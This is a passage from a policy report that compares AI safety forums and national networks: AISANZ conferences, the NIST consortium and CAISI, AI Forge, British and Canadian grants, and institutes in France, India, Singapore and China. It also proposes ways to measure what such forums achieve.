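AISANZ borrowed much of the Australian format for its two-day New Zealand conference in 2026. *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* explains that people apply for a ticket and a committee reviews each application within five working days, to get a mix of academics, officials and companies and to keep out sales pitches. AISANZ planned lectures and films for the first day, and roundtables on safety problems in New Zealand for the second, followed by an afternoon of talks and workshops run by participants. AISANZ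 could draw on a local meetup with more than 350 members.

Unlike in Sydney, participants choose some of the topics. This may suit a mixed group, because meetings seem to work best for people who already share a problem, and a participant who proposes a session on automated benefit decisions will attract others who care about that problem. But participants who choose their own sessions may stay with their own profession. The published plans include no measure of either effect.

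*What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference*, about an earlier event where participants also set the programme, notes that few organisers of such events had published what they learned. The 2024 American listening session did leave a written record of what its participants requested. The published material from New Zealand and Australia consists of speeches and reflections, so it is hard to compare any of these forums by their results.

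### What a forum would have to record

Forum organisers could learn much more about their event's effects with little extra work. In 2024, the Australian forum had more applicants than its venue could hold. If the committee had chosen attendees by lottery from all the suitable applicants, those who missed out would have been a fair comparison group. Any later difference between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, would have been an effect of the forum.

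Suppose 200 suitable people apply to a forum and 100 get in. Organisers could compare how many joint projects each group has a year or two later, but one forum is too small for that comparison to be reliable. The studies of scientific meetings suggest about two extra partnerships per hundred people. If the group that missed out formed eight partnerships, chance alone could easily make the attendees' total three higher or lower, so a real gain of two could not be distinguished from chance. Several forums or countries would have to pool their results.

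A more common outcome would be easier to detect. The organisers could ask everyone whether, in the past six months, they had given or received help with an AI safety problem from someone in another profession. If 45 of the 100 people who attended said yes, against 25 of the 100 who were turned away, that would be strong evidence that attending made a difference, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13. A gap of 10 would be inconclusive. People who were turned away have less reason to answer a survey, so the organisers should also look up both groups in public records such as papers, grants and submissions to parliament.

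Before the forum, the organisers could also ask each participant which people on the guest list they already knew, which would have identified the 15 pairs from one research centre in 2024. They could assign people to workshop tables at random, with a lawyer, an engineer and a social scientist at each, and keep the seating plan. Even if the forum admitted everyone, they could then compare people who shared a table with people who did not. They should wait at least a year before the last survey, since partnerships between disciplines start slowly.

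Partnerships are still outputs, and a forum needs records that others can check to show an outcome. In July 2026 participants wanted a bigger budget for the institute, and by December a parliamentary committee had recommended one. But Chaney had already asked for one in April, so this sequence is weak evidence that the forum influenced the committee. It would help if the organisers recorded each request with its date, the official who could grant it and the person who would follow it up, and reported on the list at the next forum. The institute could also record how it first heard of each partner and recruit.

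In the welfare case, the evidence might link a workshop where a lawyer met an engineer to an audit they did together, then to the department's decision to enclose an appeal form with every refusal, and finally to a count of wrongful denials before and after. Each step leaves a document or a person who can confirm it. The American genome programme's claim to have influenced the law on gene patents is convincing for the same reason. Organisers can collect most of this evidence afterwards if they keep in touch with participants, but before the forum opens they have to ask who already knows whom.

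## Standing national networks for AI safety

If the welfare lawyer is to reach an engineer eight months after a two-day forum, somebody must have set up an arrangement that continues after it ends. Countries have tried several kinds. The United States signed up hundreds of organisations as members. Britain and Canada pay outside researchers. France and India link existing bodies, while Singapore and China have built on universities and research institutes. Nearly all of these arrangements date from 2024 or later, and none seems to have a published independent evaluation. The available evidence covers who may join, who gets paid, and what happened when the politics changed.

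### The American consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced a consortium in November 2023 to work with the country's new AI safety institute. Its membership was wider than that of most AI safety bodies. The first members, which NIST (2024) listed the following February, included Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Bank of America, a university business school, small non-profits and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation.

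Each member of the consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal agency and an outside organisation share staff, data and facilities. The agency can contribute almost anything except money, so although the consortium was open to many professions, it paid none of them to take part. A large company can easily absorb the cost of lending an engineer, but a union or a law school has to find money for the staff time in its own budget.

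Working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, testing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models. The members, by then more than 290, first met in person in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes work they presented on three topics: a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage risk, ways to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the difficulty of preventing misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

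The template resembles the shared forms that academics and civil society groups had requested at the listening session three months earlier, but it records precautions rather than the harms they wanted to record. All three are plausible products of joint work, though their scope is much narrower than the membership's.

In February 2025, after the change of government, Fortune (2025) discussed the prospect of deep cuts at the institute, but noted that the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. That June, Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The consortium had stopped taking new members by the end of 2024. NIST expected to reopen applications in 2025 but did not do so until 29 May 2026.

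FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called this the first news of the consortium in some time, and criticised NIST for not publishing records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The criticism is slightly unfair because NIST had published an account of the December meeting, but a page about one meeting doesn't let an outsider judge what nearly 300 organisations did in a year. NIST's own timetable also suggests a long lull. In July 2026, its *AI Consortium FAQs* predicted that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, 20 months after the members had met.

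The revived body is called the NIST AI Consortium, and NIST wants it to focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Four of its six task groups work respectively on draft testing standards, evaluation methods, templates for documenting data and models, and tools for assessing risks and impacts. A fifth restarts the earlier work on chemical and biological security. The sixth has "bias" in its name but works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis.

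By October 2026 NIST was asking applicants for expertise in "super intelligence", a term that had replaced "AI" almost everywhere on its joining page. The original 2023 call had also asked for expertise in safety, fairness, red-teaming and socio-technical methods, which study people and machines together. The page no longer listed these, but it still listed governance, economic analysis, workforce skills and psychometrics. A researcher who studies why claimants don't appeal would have more trouble than an economist in finding a suitable heading.

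The terms of membership also limit who can take part and what they can say. Individuals cannot join, and an organisation's contract must name everyone who helps, even informally. Members may describe their role in public only by using a paragraph written by NIST, which makes clear that NIST endorses no products, and they must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. NIST has a good reason to control the wording, since firms might otherwise advertise membership as an endorsement. But these rules also apply to a law professor who thinks that a task group has made a mistake. Members accept the restrictions when they sign, whereas the chair of the genome project's working group resigned when officials interfered with its public positions.

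Under the same administration, the part of the network that officials found useful for national security kept growing, while the part open to unions and universities sat idle. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that a government taskforce on testing had grown to more than ten agencies. The taskforce began with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

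By the autumn the centre had a third name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its mandate is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The small office is therefore both the companies' contact and their examiner, and its agreements with them are voluntary. Chris Fall, who was director in May, described its work as "independent, rigorous measurement science". Outsiders could check this description if the centre published more of its results.

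### AI Forge

In June 2026 the American government started AI Forge, a network that does have money for universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, created it with NIST's centre. NSF describes it as a forum of universities, companies and agencies that will fund and manage university-led research. Companies are to contribute computing power, models and expertise.

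DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do, and DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses. By August, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT to the University of Central Arkansas.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that a contractor runs for the forum, explains how projects are chosen. A non-profit called Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities, and each may submit one five-page abstract on one research challenge. A governing council chooses teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, plus computing. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project, and teams are expected to release their results under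 open licences so that people outside the forum can use them.

A US Department of War announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, lists AI Forge at $40 million. The full amount would pay for 26 projects of the maximum size, or about one for every five universities on the list.

This is a far stronger way to get universities, companies and officials to work together than the consortium, because a project has a budget, a deadline and a named person in charge. It is also much narrower. Representatives of AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges before anyone asked universities for proposals. The challenges fell under interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attack. Synthetic biologists at Berkeley similarly settled their research aims before asking anthropologists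 to help.

The rules don't exclude lawyers or sociologists, and a team may include people from several universities. But they favour teams that already exist, because if a university sends in more than one abstract, the organisers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements. An engineer teaming up with a lawyer for the first time will rarely be the first to submit. Researchers on work visas can take part but cannot lead or co-lead a project.

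DARPA openly tells companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems, which means firms will help design the checks on their own products. NSF justifies the programme by arguing that these problems matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use, so companies would not work on them by themselves. Both points can be right. A test of whether an AI agent stays within its authorised limits is worth having even if the agent's maker helped design it, provided that someone else can run it.

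In August the website showed no active projects or published outcomes. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* presents a second cycle with nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The challenges include verifying scientific results from AI systems that know more than any human expert and controlling AI systems that carry out research on their own. The programme follows the AI action plan of the administration that created it, so nobody knows how it would fare under another.

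### Grants in Britain and Canada

Britain's institute also funds outside researchers. In October 2024, with the public body that funds engineering research, it opened a programme on "systemic safety", which covers how hospitals, banks and other parts of society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. The first phase offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000. The welfare case would have suited the programme well. A lawyer, a social scientist and an engineer could have applied together to study wrongful denials, and the grant would have paid for their time.

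In February 2025 the government renamed the institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Fortune reports that the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation. Ministers said the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. A study of whether an AI agent wrongly rejects disabled claimants would be harder to fit into that remit, although such failures hurt people now.

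The institute's larger fund, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its partners included the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

The Alignment Project invites proposals from economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. The economists it seeks are mostly incentive theorists, who might work out how to reward a model for truthful answers when the person judging them has less information than the model. That work is valuable, but it differs from calculating what a contractor should pay for a wrongful denial. Officials who want company donors to renew their funding may also hesitate to support research that embarrasses those companies,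 though no evidence has appeared that this has affected a decision.

Canada has gone further in giving other disciplines a say. Its government set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, and C$27 million of that goes through CIFAR, a research charity that supported work on neural networks when few others did. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, jointly direct the research programme. A lawyer therefore helps decide which projects get funded, whereas in most of the other arrangements lawyers can at most apply for funding.

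CIFAR began with small one-year projects and then added larger teams, which it calls solution networks. One of these brings engineers and legal scholars together to help courts deal with fake evidence made by AI. This is the closest existing match to the team that the welfare case needs. It starts from a problem that both professions already recognise, and the studies of scientific meetings suggest that people from different backgrounds work together best when they share such a problem.

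A grant creates a team but not necessarily a network. When the money runs out, an engineer on the team has no duty to answer the lawyer's calls, and neither has to help anyone else with a similar problem. Most of the European research networks that Brussels funded in the 2000s wound down in this way. CIFAR tries to reduce this problem by convening its researchers between projects, and the British institute has staff who work on the same problems as its grant holders. Neither body seems to have published how often these efforts lead to new collaborations.

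### Linking existing bodies in France and India

In January 2025 the French government announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, known as INESIA, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA links four public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, which does research in computer science; the national laboratory that tests and certifies products; and PEReN, a team of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers the institute together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

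This design meant the institute could start without a long round of hiring, because its staff already have permanent jobs, laboratories and security clearances. Regulators with a complaint about an algorithm can already call on PEReN's engineers, which is help that few countries offer their regulators.

The disadvantage is that each body keeps its own director, budget and priorities, which was also a weakness of the European research networks. INESIA does not seem to have a published budget of its own, which leaves its coordinators little to bargain with. All four members are technical state bodies. Law faculties and advice charities may be consulted, but they are not members.

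India announced its institute in the same month. A small central office under the government's IndiaAI Mission coordinates research by universities and other organisations. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it assigned about 20 crore rupees (roughly $2.5 million) to safe and trusted AI, only 0.2% of the total of some 10,372 crore. Most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups and applications.

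The first eight projects were mainly technical, covering subjects such as making a model forget data and reducing bias. One went to CivicDataLab, a civil society group, for a tool that lets people outside a company audit an algorithm. Such groups are more often invited to meetings than paid to do research. A weakness of hub-and-spoke arrangements is that each spoke deals with the centre and may never deal with the others. If the spokes working on bias and audits do not share data, India has eight separate grants rather than a network. The hub could use its own records to map which spokes work together.

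### Institutes built on universities in Singapore and China

Singapore designated an existing centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024. The Digital Trust Centre had opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. Its researchers are university employees, who can publish and supervise students. The government gets technical advice without matching company salaries in the civil service.

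The centre's expertise is mainly technical because the government set it up to develop tools for protecting data and checking digital systems. Its host has social scientists and policy scholars on the same campus, but sharing a campus doesn't guarantee that they will work with the centre's researchers. Cummings and Kiesler's research suggests that working at the same university at least removes much of the difficulty of coordinating.

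In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research, with both American and Chinese institutions taking part. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It is useful to a funder who needs a list of topics, but it is unknown whether any funder has changed its plans because of it.

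China presented its equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank linked to the industry ministry. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the public policy scholar Xue Lan, so it has covered social science from the start.

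The association's first purpose was to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. Testing remained with the member institutions, several of which evaluate models. The association may still help people inside China meet, but it publishes little about joint projects. Its members also depend on the state for money and permission, so they seem unlikely to press the government over, say, an automated welfare system.

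### Joint work, disciplines and changes of government

The arrangements differ in what their members do together, whether they pay for expertise outside computer science, and how they have coped with political change.

| Network | Joint work | Law, economics and social science | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consortium | Unpaid working groups, few public results | Admitted as members, unpaid | Idle for over a year, then refocused |
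| AI Forge | Funded projects with companies and agencies | Eligible, but all topics are technical | Not yet tested |
| British grants | Within each funded team | Funded, with a narrower remit since 2025 | Continued after the 2024 election |
| Canadian programme (CIFAR) | Within funded teams and networks | Funded, and a law professor co-directs | New prime minister, same party |
| France's INESIA | Between technical state bodies | No seat | Continued under new prime ministers |
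| India's institute | Within each spoke | A few projects, including one by a civil society group | Not yet tested |
| Singapore's institute | University staff, with foreign institutes | Mostly outside the institute | Not yet tested |
| China's association | Mainly contact with foreign bodies | Policy scholars among the leaders | No comparable change |

The arrangements differ more in funding than in legal form. Where nobody pays for members' time, joint work tends to go to people whose employers have a reason to lend them, which in AI means companies and security agencies. Canada's programme does best at including different disciplines because it pays the lawyers and lets one of them help choose the projects. But it is small, with C$27 million over five years, or C$5.4 million a year, to cover every topic in AI safety for the whole country.

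The British case is the best evidence that a network can survive an election. A Conservative government founded the institute and, in May 2024, announced the systemic safety grants. Labour won power in July, and the grants opened in October. But both parties wanted the institute, so this was an easy test. The American consortium faced a harder one, because the new president had promised to undo much of his predecessor's AI policy. The consortium formally continued to exist and kept most of its members, but it stopped holding publicly visible meetings and later returned with a different purpose.

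A change of government can therefore change an organisation's subject without closing it. A fairness researcher loses about as much when a network drops her subject as when it closes. None of these arrangements seems to have the kind of protection that Congress gave the genome programme when it fixed the programme's share of the budget in law. A signed grant gives weaker protection, since a minister who loses interest will usually let existing projects finish.

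Nobody yet knows which arrangement makes AI safer. The bodies report their numbers of members, grants and documents. The British and American institutes also report the weaknesses they find in models, and companies have fixed some of these before release. Those fixes are a safety outcome, but the institutes' own staff did most of the testing, so the fixes are evidence for employing good testers and only weak evidence for the value of the networks around them.

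### What a small country gets from the others

Australia, Canada and Singapore also belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became its coordinator.

The main benefit for a small country is sharing the work of preparing tests. In an exercise published in 2025, Singapore's institute led other members in testing two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and Farsi. Suppose it costs £30,000 to prepare and check the questions in one language. Ten institutes that each covered all ten languages would spend £3 million in total. If each prepared one language and shared it, they would spend £300,000 plus the cost of agreeing on a common method, a saving that matters most to the smallest institutes.

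Researchers could download both models in that exercise, so no member needed a company's permission. The network cannot guarantee access to the most capable systems, which companies keep on their own computers. The American centre's aims may also conflict with those of other members. NIST says the centre's tasks include representing the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A regulator in a small country may get excellent testing methods from the network, but should not count on American help in building a case for new rules.

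The network also does not connect people inside a country, since its members are government institutes that mostly send technical staff. In the welfare case, it could supply a reliable test of whether the agent treats a letter in Malay as fairly as one in English. The department would still need an engineer to run the test, a lawyer to say which denials were wrong, and someone in the country whose job is to put them in touch.
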